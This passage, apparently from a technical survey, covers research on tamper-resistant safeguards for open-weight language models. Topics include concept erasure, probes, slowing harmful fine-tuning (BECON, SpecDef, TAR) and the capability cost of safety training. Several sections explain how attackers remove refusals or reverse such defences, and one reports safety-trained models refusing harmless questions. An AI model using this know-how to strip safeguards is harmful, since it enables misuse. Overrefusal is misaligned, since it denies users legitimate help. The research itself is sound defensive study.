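An encrypted message is the extreme case, since it contains all the information in the original text but an observer without the key can extract almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable, so computation can increase usable information even though it cannot increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same contrast for neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

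Information hidden from one observer may still be recoverable by another. Xu and colleagues trained features on three datasets to prevent one kind of neural network from recovering a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. That kind of network generally failed to recover the attribute, but other kinds succeeded.

LEACE raises the possibility that a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form that no practical classifier could read. Encryption cannot protect the information behind a refusal from someone who has the whole model. The model has to decode that information to refuse, so the released weights include the decoder. A developer can therefore hide the information only from someone who lacks the compute to run the model.

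### How probe results mislead

A result from Thomas Cover in 1965 explains why a successful probe may also prove little. Take *p* points in *n* dimensions and label each one harmful or harmless in any way at all. There are 2ᵖ labelings. The number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is:

C(p, n) = 2 × [the sum, for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, of the number of ways to choose *i* items from *p* − 1]

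*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines how Cover derived this count by adding one point at a time. For some labelings of the existing points, the boundary can tilt to put the new point on either side, so each of those labelings becomes two. For the rest, the boundary fixes the new point's label. A labeling doubles when its boundary can pass through the new point, and this requirement uses up one dimension, so C(p, n − 1) labelings double. Hence C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1).

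If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the dimension in the count goes up by one. A line can therefore produce C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings of the four XOR points. The two exceptions are XOR and its reverse.

A flat boundary through the origin can separate every labeling of a set of points when there are no more points than dimensions, and half of all labelings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the expected maximum number of separable patterns as twice the dimension. A probe on 4,000-dimensional activations could therefore separate 2,000 requests perfectly even if the labels were random. An examiner has to test the probe on requests outside its training set before concluding that the model represents harm.

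Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, roughly meaning that they have no special alignment. Real activations often cluster in fewer dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labelings are then separable and the exact number is harder to find.

Testing on the same data is just as misleading when a probe fails. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after LEACE, a fully trained linear probe must perform at chance on the data used to fit the erasure, so this result is no evidence about new data. On new data, the class averages usually differ somewhat again. The squared difference grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so erasing a concept from a wide model takes a large sample.

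### The cost of removing the information completely

A developer could go further and try to make the representation fully independent of harm, so that no classifier of any kind could recover information about harm from it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum prediction error that results from forcing such independence. They studied fairness between groups of people, but the mathematics applies to any two groups.

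Suppose the groups are harmful and harmless requests, and the useful task is to tell whether a request concerns chemistry. Suppose also that 70% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones concern chemistry. If the representation is independent of harm, any classifier that uses it must label requests "chemistry" at the same rate *r* in both groups. Its error rate is then at least |0.7 − *r*| on harmful requests and at least |*r* − 0.3| on harmless ones. For any *r*, the two error rates sum to at least 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more.

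In general, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates, the proportions for which the correct answer is "yes". If the task is to identify harmful requests, the base rates are 1 and 0, so the error rates sum to at least 1. A model that refused everything or nothing would do as well, so complete removal makes selective refusal impossible.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, however rare one of them is. In the chemistry example, a classifier with *r* = 0.3 could make no mistakes on harmless requests and err on 40% of harmful ones. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the overall error rate would be only 0.4%. Erasing a concept can therefore reduce average performance only slightly even when the bound is large. A developer also might not mind poor performance on harmful requests.

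Erasing harm from a representation while keeping the topic also leaves harm detectable. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a representation cannot simultaneously hide an attribute overall, keep a useful signal associated with it, and hide the attribute among examples with the same value of that signal. Suppose a chemistry score averages 1 on chemistry requests and 0 on others, whether or not they are harmful. If 70% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones are about chemistry, the score averages 0.7 for harmful requests and 0.3 for harmless ones. The simplest edit that equalizes those averages lowers every harmful request's score by 0.4 relative to harmless requests on the same topic. Anyone who compares requests within a topic can then see the shift.

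He and colleagues found this leak in representations of chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, the representations still revealed tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who used only the representations did worse at detecting tubes overall than one who guessed from the diagnosis. The experiment used image models, but the proof does not depend on the type of data. An auditor looking for a hidden safety signal should therefore search within topics as well as across all requests.

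### Making harmful retraining slow

If the information has to stay, only the mechanism is left to target, and one way to protect the mechanism is to make fine-tuning slow. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to prepare a model so that it is slow to learn harmful tasks but not useful ones.

Their method uses the curvature of the training error, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. Picture the error as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training has to take small steps, because large ones would overshoot from one side to the other. But small steps make slow progress along the floor. The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a suitably bowl-shaped error and a standard step size, the squared distance to the solution after *t* steps is at most:

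(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (squared distance at the start)

After a hundred steps, this limit falls to less than 0.003% of its starting value when κ = 10, but only to 99% when κ = 10,000.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions. The harmful task must have a much larger κ when the attacker uses the model's features instead of the raw data. The original task's κ must be no larger than before, and the model must still perform well on that task. Their theory covers a linear model that turns data into features, and an attacker who trains a linear classifier on those features without changing them. In their tests, the method also worked on deep image networks, which the theory does not cover.

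Immunization of this kind depends on harmful and useful data differing. In the linear theory, each dataset has directions along which it varies most, and how much protection is possible depends on the angles between the two sets of directions. If they line up perfectly, no choice of features can make the harmful task slow to learn and the useful one fast. Entanglement is meant to exploit overlap between safety and capability, so a developer who also wanted immunization would have to create that overlap while keeping harmful tasks distinguishable from useful ones.

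### Why the condition number is not enough

The formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so an attacker's actual distance may be much smaller. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

Consider a two-parameter example in which the error is ½(10,000*a*² + *b*²), *a* and *b* both start at 1, and the condition number is 10,000. One gradient-descent step of size 1/10,000 takes *a* to 0 and barely moves *b*, but the error falls from about 5,000 to 0.5. Training is slow only along *b*, which contributes almost nothing to the error. If harmful behaviour depends mainly on a steep direction, such as *a*, the attacker may need very few steps.

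Nguyen and colleagues prove upper and lower limits that also depend on the gradient, the slope of the error. Slowing an attacker reliably requires a large condition number and small gradients on the harmful task, meaning the error is nearly flat at the released model. Their method, BECON, estimates how much one step of harmful training would improve the model at the harmful task and penalises the model for that improvement.

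They compared the two ingredients on Llama-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. When the fine-tuned model had no special protection, a moderation model flagged 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

BECON's protection weakened when the attacker trained for longer. After five passes over purely harmful data, the moderation model flagged 1% of answers, but after a hundred passes it flagged 52.5%, close to the results for two older defences. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON also lowered accuracy on one set of science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%, although a general knowledge score fell by only half a point and a truthfulness score rose. The paper's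 proofs assume a bowl-shaped error and training on the full dataset at every step, neither of which describes ordinary language-model training.

### The limit on slowing methods

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, present a stronger way to slow training and prove that it offers little protection against a determined attacker. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites some of a model's weight matrices to greatly increase the curvature of its training error without changing its outputs. Training steps of normal size then make the model collapse, and steps small enough to be stable are too small to have any effect. The rewrite took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters.

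Even at extreme settings, SpecDef changed scores on several standard tests by no more than about one percentage point. It does hurt users who want to adapt the model, because it blocks training on harmless data as well as harmful data. It also doesn't tie safety to capability. The model computes what it computed before, so deleting its refusal direction without training would presumably still work.

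SpecDef also creates a problem for outside auditors, who use fine-tuning, among other methods, to measure what a model could do without its safeguards. If fine-tuning failed, they would learn more about SpecDef than about the model's abilities. The developer can avoid this by giving auditors the original weights, which behave identically to the protected ones but train normally.

Rosati and colleagues then prove their limit in two steps. They first show that, under their assumptions, any change that can raise a model's steepest curvature as high as the defender likes while leaving its outputs nearly the same must work by enlarging the largest stretching factor of the model's weight matrices, which is the most that a matrix can lengthen a vector. They then show that an attacker who knows enough can reverse the effect with resources that grow only linearly with model size. If the defender has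 raised the largest stretching factor to *M*, the attacker can reduce it to the *k*th root of *M* with a model about *k* times as large. When *M* is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the factor to a thousand, and tripling it reduces the factor to a hundred.

The size of the attacker's model therefore grows with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many parameters when the multiplier was 100,000, and about ten times as many when it was 10 million. This was on top of SpecDef itself, which had already more than doubled the model's size. Attackers could manage a tenfold increase in a model that small. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the same increase would stop many individuals, but Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state.

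The proof covers feed-forward networks with bounded inputs and non-linear steps that do not amplify signals too sharply. Rosati and colleagues extend it to common modern designs under further technical conditions. They also claim that any method that works by slowing harmful training is open to the same attack. This claim goes beyond the theorem, because they dismiss other ways of slowing training, such as trapping it in a poor solution, by citing earlier theory and failed attempts. BECON's plateaus are a borderline case because they depend on small gradients and the method changes the model's behaviour as well as its curvature.

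The analysis excludes attackers who can train a comparable model from scratch or train a new model to imitate the released one. It also excludes attacks that use prompts without training. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental damage from deliberate attack. SpecDef remains useful against accidental damage, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents is unlikely to undo the protection by mistake.

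The theorem also does not rule out entanglement. Slowing methods try to keep an attacker from reaching a harmful model, while entanglement is meant to leave the attacker with a model that is no longer capable. SEAM, for example, is a training method designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy general ability. Faster training would not help an attacker if every way of making the model unsafe also destroyed its capability.

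No design can ensure that every way of removing a safeguard also damages capability. Developers already build helpful-only models, so capable weights without the safeguard exist. An attacker with enough data and computing power could in principle train towards such weights from any starting point, using no more of either than it would take to build a helpful-only model from scratch. Entanglement can only make that route longer or harder to find, and no theorem yet gives a minimum length.

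Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to conventional security for stronger guarantees, including hardware that verifies what software it is running and encryption that permits only approved computations. Either could keep part of a downloaded model's computation out of the user's control, providing a protected place to run a monitor, which downloaded models now lack.

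## Multi-task experiments on the cost of shared training

Entangling safety with capability means using one set of parameters for both. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains a single network on several tasks at once, have long measured how sharing parameters affects performance. Most of their experiments involve ordinary tasks and no attacker, but they still help estimate how much capability a developer might give up and how much that depends on the training method.

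### Which tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on about 4 million pictures from scans of about 600 buildings. The five tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating which way each surface faces, finding distinctive points and finding edges. They trained one network for each of the 31 possible combinations of tasks, so they could compare learning a task alone with learning it alongside others.

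When a small network of about 4 million parameters learned all five tasks together, its average error was 19% worse than that of five single-task networks of the same size. But those five networks used five times as much computation in total. When Standley and colleagues shrank them so that their total computation matched the shared network's, the shared network did 0.3% better. A developer who entangles safety with capability is not adding a second network, so the comparison at equal computation is more relevant.

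The effects on a pair of tasks were often uneven. Learning surface direction improved each of the other four tasks, while surface direction itself got about 5% worse on average. The effects also depended on the size of the network. In the small network, edge detection was 35% worse when paired with object labelling, but in a network of 16.5 million parameters the same pairing made it 28% better. The average change across all pairs went from a 1% loss to a 14% gain, although a few very large gains account for much of that.

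Extra capacity tended to reduce interference, but the results for individual task pairs in the two networks were almost uncorrelated (0.08). A test on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to whether safety and a particular ability will interfere with each other in a larger one.

### Gradient surgery and its critics

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, tried to remove interference between tasks from the training steps themselves. They argued that opposing gradients do little harm unless one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the error surface curves sharply. A training step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients indicate.

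Their method, PCGrad, checks whether two tasks' gradients point in opposing directions, meaning that *g*_A · *g*_B is negative. If so, it removes the opposing part of each:

*g*_A′ = *g*_A − [(*g*_A · *g*_B) / |*g*_B|²] *g*_B

Suppose *g*_A is (1, 0) and *g*_B is (−2, 2). Their sum is (−1, 2), and a step of size 0.01 against it raises the error on A by 0.01 and lowers the error on B by 0.06. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which sum to (0.5, 2.5). A step of the same size against this sum lowers the error on both tasks, by 0.005 on A and 0.04 on B, but the total error falls by 0.045 instead of 0.05. PCGrad leaves gradients unchanged when they don't conflict.

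Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad brought an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on one set of robot-control problems. But *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) pointed out that PCGrad works well only if it processes the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

Two papers then questioned whether such methods were needed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding up the task errors and applying the standard stabilising techniques from single-task training matched or beat the complex methods. It suggests that those methods may work partly by reducing overfitting. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) also found no gain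 over traditional training in large experiments on language and vision.

Some of the apparent performance loss from shared training may therefore come from a badly tuned baseline. The same caution applies to the alignment tax, since researchers always measure it under a particular training recipe.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Language-model developers mostly use two kinds of training after the initial stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using mathematics, science, logic and coding tasks.

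When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on four tasks one after another, supervised fine-tuning cut its logic score from 31% to 9% and its mathematics score from 83% to 78%. Reinforcement learning in stages raised the logic score to 43% and the science score from 35% to 49%. But when they mixed the four datasets, supervised fine-tuning improved every score. Most of the damage therefore came from learning the tasks in sequence, which is how developers usually add safety training.

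Their explanation turns on how the reinforcement-learning method they used, GRPO, scores answers. The model writes a group of *G* answers to each question, and the gradient is:

(1/*G*) Σₖ *A*ₖ *S*ₖ

Here *S*ₖ is the direction in parameter space that would make answer *k* more likely, and *A*ₖ is how far the answer's score lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations. The *A*ₖ always sum to zero, so whatever the directions have in common cancels out. If two of four answers are right, for example, the values are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the common part. Zhu and colleagues prove that interference between tasks under supervised fine-tuning is limited only by the size of the gradients, while under reinforcement learning it is limited by how much the model's own answers vary.

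The measured weight changes fit this account. The average change had a length of 7.4 under supervised fine-tuning and about 0.03 under reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between different tasks' changes was roughly 0.1 to 1 under supervised fine-tuning and about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning. High similarity alone does not explain the harm, though, because two changes that point the same way should help each other, and only some of the pairs pointed in opposite directions.

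If the pattern holds for safety, reinforcement learning would cost less capability but would also create little of the gradient coupling that entanglement needs.

### Reasoning and tool use

Reinforcement learning doesn't always avoid interference. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied models that reason in text and call a search engine. They trained versions on the reasoning text only, on the search calls only, and on both, and had each version answer every question 50 times. They then fitted a model in which each ability, and each pair of abilities trained together, adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient for the pair works out as:

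interaction = *z*(both) − *z*(reasoning only) − *z*(tools only) + *z*(untrained)

where *z* is the log-odds. The coefficient was negative for most questions, and Li and colleagues call this interference. But a negative value can occur even when joint training helps. Suppose the untrained model is right 50% of the time and each specialised model 73%. If the gains simply added up, the jointly trained model would be right 88% of the time. If it scores 82%, the coefficient is about −0.5, although the joint model beats both specialists. The negative values were also concentrated on questions that either ability could already solve alone, where one would expect diminishing returns.

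Their second experiment is better evidence that shared training hurts performance. They froze the original model and trained separate adapters (small sets of added weights) for reasoning and search. On seven question-answering tests, the average share of exactly correct answers was 0.399 with separate adapters, up from 0.336 with fully shared training. A single shared adapter with the same total capacity did about as well as the fully shared model, so the gain came from separation, not from extra parameters.

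Zhu and colleagues treat perpendicular gradients as the reason tasks coexist, whereas Li and colleagues found them between reasoning and tool use and treat them as the cause of the interference. A small step along one of two perpendicular gradients hardly affects the other task, so averaging the gradients halves each task's progress per step, which slows learning but does no damage. Li and colleagues' adapters show that sharing hurt performance, but the angle alone doesn't explain why.

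### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured one of the largest losses from safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. They used two datasets, one pairing harmful questions with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, and the other giving long reasoning before each safe answer.

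Training on short refusals cut the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, and its rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. Training on reasoned answers cut accuracy only to 56.3%, but left the harmful rate at 30.8%. The model's earlier reasoning training had raised its accuracy from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised its harmful rate from 16.7% to 60.4%. The short refusals therefore removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

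Some of Huang and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable. Training another model, LIMO32B, on the reasoned answers made it less capable but no safer. Its science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its harmful rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Training a DeepSeek model on the same data lowered its science score by only one point and reduced its harmful rate from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had generated the data, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that models keep more of their abilities when they learn from their own answers.

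The short-refusal data may also have taught the model to stop thinking early. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off. It also cites a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Several other methods are also designed to keep safety updates from affecting capability.

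### Removing capability directions from safety updates

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* estimates which directions matter for general ability from the gradients on two small sets of examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then removes those directions from each safety gradient *g*:

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g* · *u*₂)*u*₂

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane as the two reference gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary supervised safety training lowered an instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3. With the projection, the score fell only to 63.0, and the gain on a test of refusing harmful requests was only slightly smaller than with ordinary training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the projection recovered less than a third of the lost instruction-following.

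The program had to keep updating the directions during training. One experiment used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The original model scored 3.33% on a hard test of factual recall, and preference training lowered this to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 3.35% when the program recalculated the directions every five steps, but 1.50% when it calculated them only once. This is direct evidence that the directions that matter for capability change during training.

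In the same paper, supervised safety training lowered instruction-following scores by about 5, 3 and 7 points in Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. This rough check shows no steady decline in the loss as models grow, whereas interference often shrank with size in Standley and colleagues' networks.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* protects a layer's outputs instead of its gradients. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations *k* by a weight matrix *W*. If a safety update Δ satisfies Δ*k* = 0 for the activations that general examples produce, then:

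(*W* + Δ)*k* = *Wk*

The layer's output on those examples stays the same. Activations on real text rarely leave any direction unused, so the method treats directions with very little activity as free. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, while a general knowledge score fell from 63.8% to 63.6%. The largest loss was about 3 points, on open-ended instructions.

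The trade-off returned as the researchers raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000. Capability improved and safety got worse, because fewer directions remained for the safety updates, as Young's tax rate predicts. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning for safety badly damaged general abilities when they used neither the projection nor the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves other tasks intact therefore does not automatically carry over to safety.

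### Training fewer weights

A simpler option is to limit how many weights safety training can change. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared training all of a model's weights with training only the small set that LoRA adds. Both versions learned from 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, with no general data.

Training every weight of Llama-3.1-8B cut its mathematics score from 45.8% to 32.6%. With LoRA, the score was 45.6%, and the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 18.3% to 0.45%. Mistral-7B lost about 6% of its general knowledge score even with LoRA.

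Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the weight changes. They compared the main input directions of each weight change with those of the original weights. The largest cosine between them was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA's changes were larger in most layers, so direction seems to have mattered more than size. But the comparison used only eight directions on each side, out of thousands, and the strongest directions in a weight matrix aren't necessarily the ones that support a given ability. Randomly chosen directions in so many dimensions would also have cosines close to zero.

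LoRA has not reliably protected capability elsewhere. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, LoRA lowered Llama's instruction-following score to 51.2, worse than the 57.1 from ordinary training. The two studies used different safety data and mostly different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained only a quarter of a language model's attention heads, the small components that determine which earlier words affect the processing of the current one. To choose them, they scored every head by multiplying two quantities: how strongly its safety and capability gradients opposed each other, and how much general ability depended on the head compared with safety, which they estimated by switching the head off. They used LoRA throughout. The table gives average scores in percent.

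| Heads trained | Llama: general ability | Llama: safety | Qwen: general ability | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

On both models, training a random quarter of the heads avoided more than 85% of the loss that training the lowest-conflict quarter avoided. Most of the benefit therefore came from training fewer heads, and choosing the lowest-conflict ones added about 3 points. The high-conflict heads were clearly worse than random ones on Qwen, but barely worse on Llama. These results make Cai and colleagues' conclusion that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss doubtful.

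Adding PCGrad also helped when Cai and colleagues trained all the heads, raising general ability from 36.8% to 59.7% on Llama and from 49.9% to 74.1% on Qwen. These gains may overstate the benefit of gradient surgery, because every method used the same training settings. Kurin and colleagues' objection still applies, since a better-tuned ordinary run might have lost much less.

### What the losses consist of

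These methods suggest that developers can avoid much of the alignment tax by keeping safety and capability apart. They offer only indirect evidence that forcing the two together would hurt performance, since none of them rewards overlap. Objectives that reward coupling could produce a different kind of overlap from the accidental kind that these methods remove.

Part of the measured drop in performance also reflects changes in how models respond rather than a loss of ability. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on safety data alone, its general knowledge score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. The test is multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues examined the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless questions. Cai and colleagues found that some models skipped the working on mathematics problems but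 sometimes still reached the right answer.

If a model scores badly because it refuses too much, an attacker who removes the refusals may recover the lost performance. A high alignment tax is therefore not evidence that safety and capability are entangled.

The tests can also miss real losses because some of them overlap with the data used to develop the methods. The null-space method's protected mathematics examples came from the same collection as one of its tests, and Cai and colleagues chose their heads partly with questions from a general knowledge test that they later used for evaluation. Abilities outside the protected set may fare worse. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, safety training lowered Qwen's score on deliberately altered language questions from 77.6 to 69.5, and projecting out the helpfulness and truthfulness directions raised it only to 69.7.

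The figures can also omit gains. *SAVeR$^2$* sets the safety tax to zero whenever reasoning improves, and Cai and colleagues' main measure of capability loss does the same when general ability improves. Neither measure can record cases where safety training makes a model more capable, which is the kind of overlap a defender would want to build.

The projection methods also remove that kind of overlap, except for PCGrad, which leaves two gradients alone when they agree. The other two delete every component in the protected directions, whether it would have helped or harmed capability. Under the null-space condition, adding Δ leaves a layer's output on general examples unchanged, and so does subtracting it. Anyone who had the original weights or could estimate Δ could therefore remove the safeguard with just as little loss of capability.

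## Experiments that force safety and capability together

Projection methods keep safety updates from interfering with capability, but this also leaves the safeguard easy to remove. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers instead train a network so that two functions share features, or so that progress on one damages the other. The earliest of these experiments dealt with image classification rather than safety.

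### Mixing classes in an image network

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, rewarded image classifiers for mixing the classes of picture in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output, even though a classifier must eventually treat each class differently.

They measured the mixing with the soft nearest neighbor loss. Imagine picking a neighbour at random for each picture in a batch, with nearby pictures more likely picks than distant ones. The loss is the average negative log probability that the neighbour belongs to the same class:

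loss = −(1/*b*) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|²/*T*) / Σₖ exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ|²/*T*) ]

Here *b* is the number of pictures and *x*ᵢ is the list of activations for picture *i*. The sum over *j* covers the other pictures in the same class, and the sum over *k* covers all the other pictures. The temperature, *T*, sets how quickly a neighbour's chance of being picked falls with distance. If each class forms its own tight cluster, the loss is near 0. If two equally common classes are thoroughly mixed, the probability is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

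Training minimised the usual classification error while maximising this loss in the hidden layers. Average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits and from 90.25% to 91.06% on pictures of clothing. On small colour photographs it rose from 89.71% to 89.90%, averaged over 100 runs. The published averages for a dataset of house numbers can't be right, because they are higher than the best individual runs.

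Frosst and colleagues think the mixing reduces overfitting by making the network more likely to group pictures by features that several classes share. They left out other techniques for reducing overfitting to isolate the effect, so a well-tuned network might gain less from the mixing.

The mixing was confined to layers before the output. Even in ordinary training, the earlier layers in the last part of one network mixed the classes more over time, while its final layer mixed them steadily less. Classes can share features in the earlier layers, but any network must separate them by the output to give them different answers. A model that refuses selectively must therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones by that point.

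### Watermarks tied to accuracy

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss to protect models from theft. A watermark here is an odd behaviour that an owner trains into a model to prove ownership later. For example, the model might misclassify any picture with a small white square in the corner. A thief can copy a model by training a new network on its answers to ordinary pictures, but the copy usually lacks the watermark.

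Jia and colleagues found that ordinary training splits the network roughly in two, with different neurons responding to watermarked and normal pictures. The split keeps the watermark from hurting accuracy but also makes the watermark easy to lose. Critics of current safety training say refusals are easy to lose for the same reason.

The method adds the soft nearest neighbor loss to training, so that watermarked pictures and normal pictures from the target class produce similar activations. The table compares it with an ordinary watermark. All figures are percentages, and survival is the share of watermarks that still worked in a stolen copy, after subtracting false positives.

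| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, entangled | Survival, ordinary | Survival, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Clothing | 90.5 | 90.3 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Spoken words | 98.1 | 97.5 | 3.6 | 41.7 |
| Clothing (ResNet) | 91.6 | 88.3 | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 85.8 | 85.4 | 7.8 | 18.7 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 54.1 | 53.9 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

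The average loss of accuracy was 0.81 percentage points, but two-thirds of the total came from one network, a ResNet, a design in which shortcuts carry information past some layers. Jia and colleagues attribute its larger loss to the lack of features shared by watermarked and normal pictures. Forcing such a network to treat them alike can make it misclassify normal pictures. Jia and colleagues also found, across many settings of the method, that robust watermarks became harder to obtain as accuracy rose.

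The watermark did become hard to remove without losing accuracy. Jia and colleagues deleted rarely used neurons from stolen copies, and by the time fewer than 20% of the watermarks survived, accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. A defender of safety training would like to reproduce this result, but the thief in these experiments was at a disadvantage because they did not know which pictures carried the watermark, whereas someone trying to remove refusals knows which requests the model refuses.

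### Blocking harmful training

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to misuse by proposing "task blocking". A model is prepared so that adapting it to a harmful task takes so much data or computing power that an adversary would do just as well starting from scratch. It should remain as useful as before for other tasks.

Their algorithm simulates an adversary's fine-tuning during the defender's own training and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack fails. In a small experiment, this largely prevented a BERT-style language model from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial training, with no simulated fine-tuning, did little to hinder the adversary. The method makes the harmful task hard to learn but, despite the name, doesn't make learning it destroy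 the model's other abilities.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a similar approach for larger language models, called TAR. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, either refusal training or the suppression of knowledge related to weapons. The program then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how well the safeguard has survived, and changes the original weights to improve that result. The training objective is:

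λ₁ × (average safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on harmless text)

The two λs set the balance. The loss on harmless text includes the model's prediction error and the squared distance between its activations and those it had before this phase of training. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome of an attack would take too much computation, so the program calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights.

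The defence depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error jumped during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then came back down, so a brief fine-tuning test would have made the model look safe. When they rewarded the model for being uncertain about the harmful answers instead, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

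Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it was much more resistant than 12 other safeguards, at similar levels of general knowledge. Studies disagree on how much TAR reduces capability. Hossain and colleagues found that it more than halved a general knowledge score before any attack, but SEAM's developers later found, in a comparison on Llama-2-7B, that it left general scores intact before an attack. The loss may therefore depend heavily on the model and on how developers apply the method.

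TAR penalizes changes to harmless activations, which protects ordinary abilities from the safeguard, and nothing in its objective rewards damage to those abilities when an attacker attacks the model. Its loss in performance is therefore not a result of entangling safety with capability.

### Four conditions for a defence

*Self-Destructing Models* and other early work left open what would count as success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out four conditions:

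- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning does not push the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has chosen. In the strong form, no amount of training does so. In the weak form, it takes more training than the attacker can afford.
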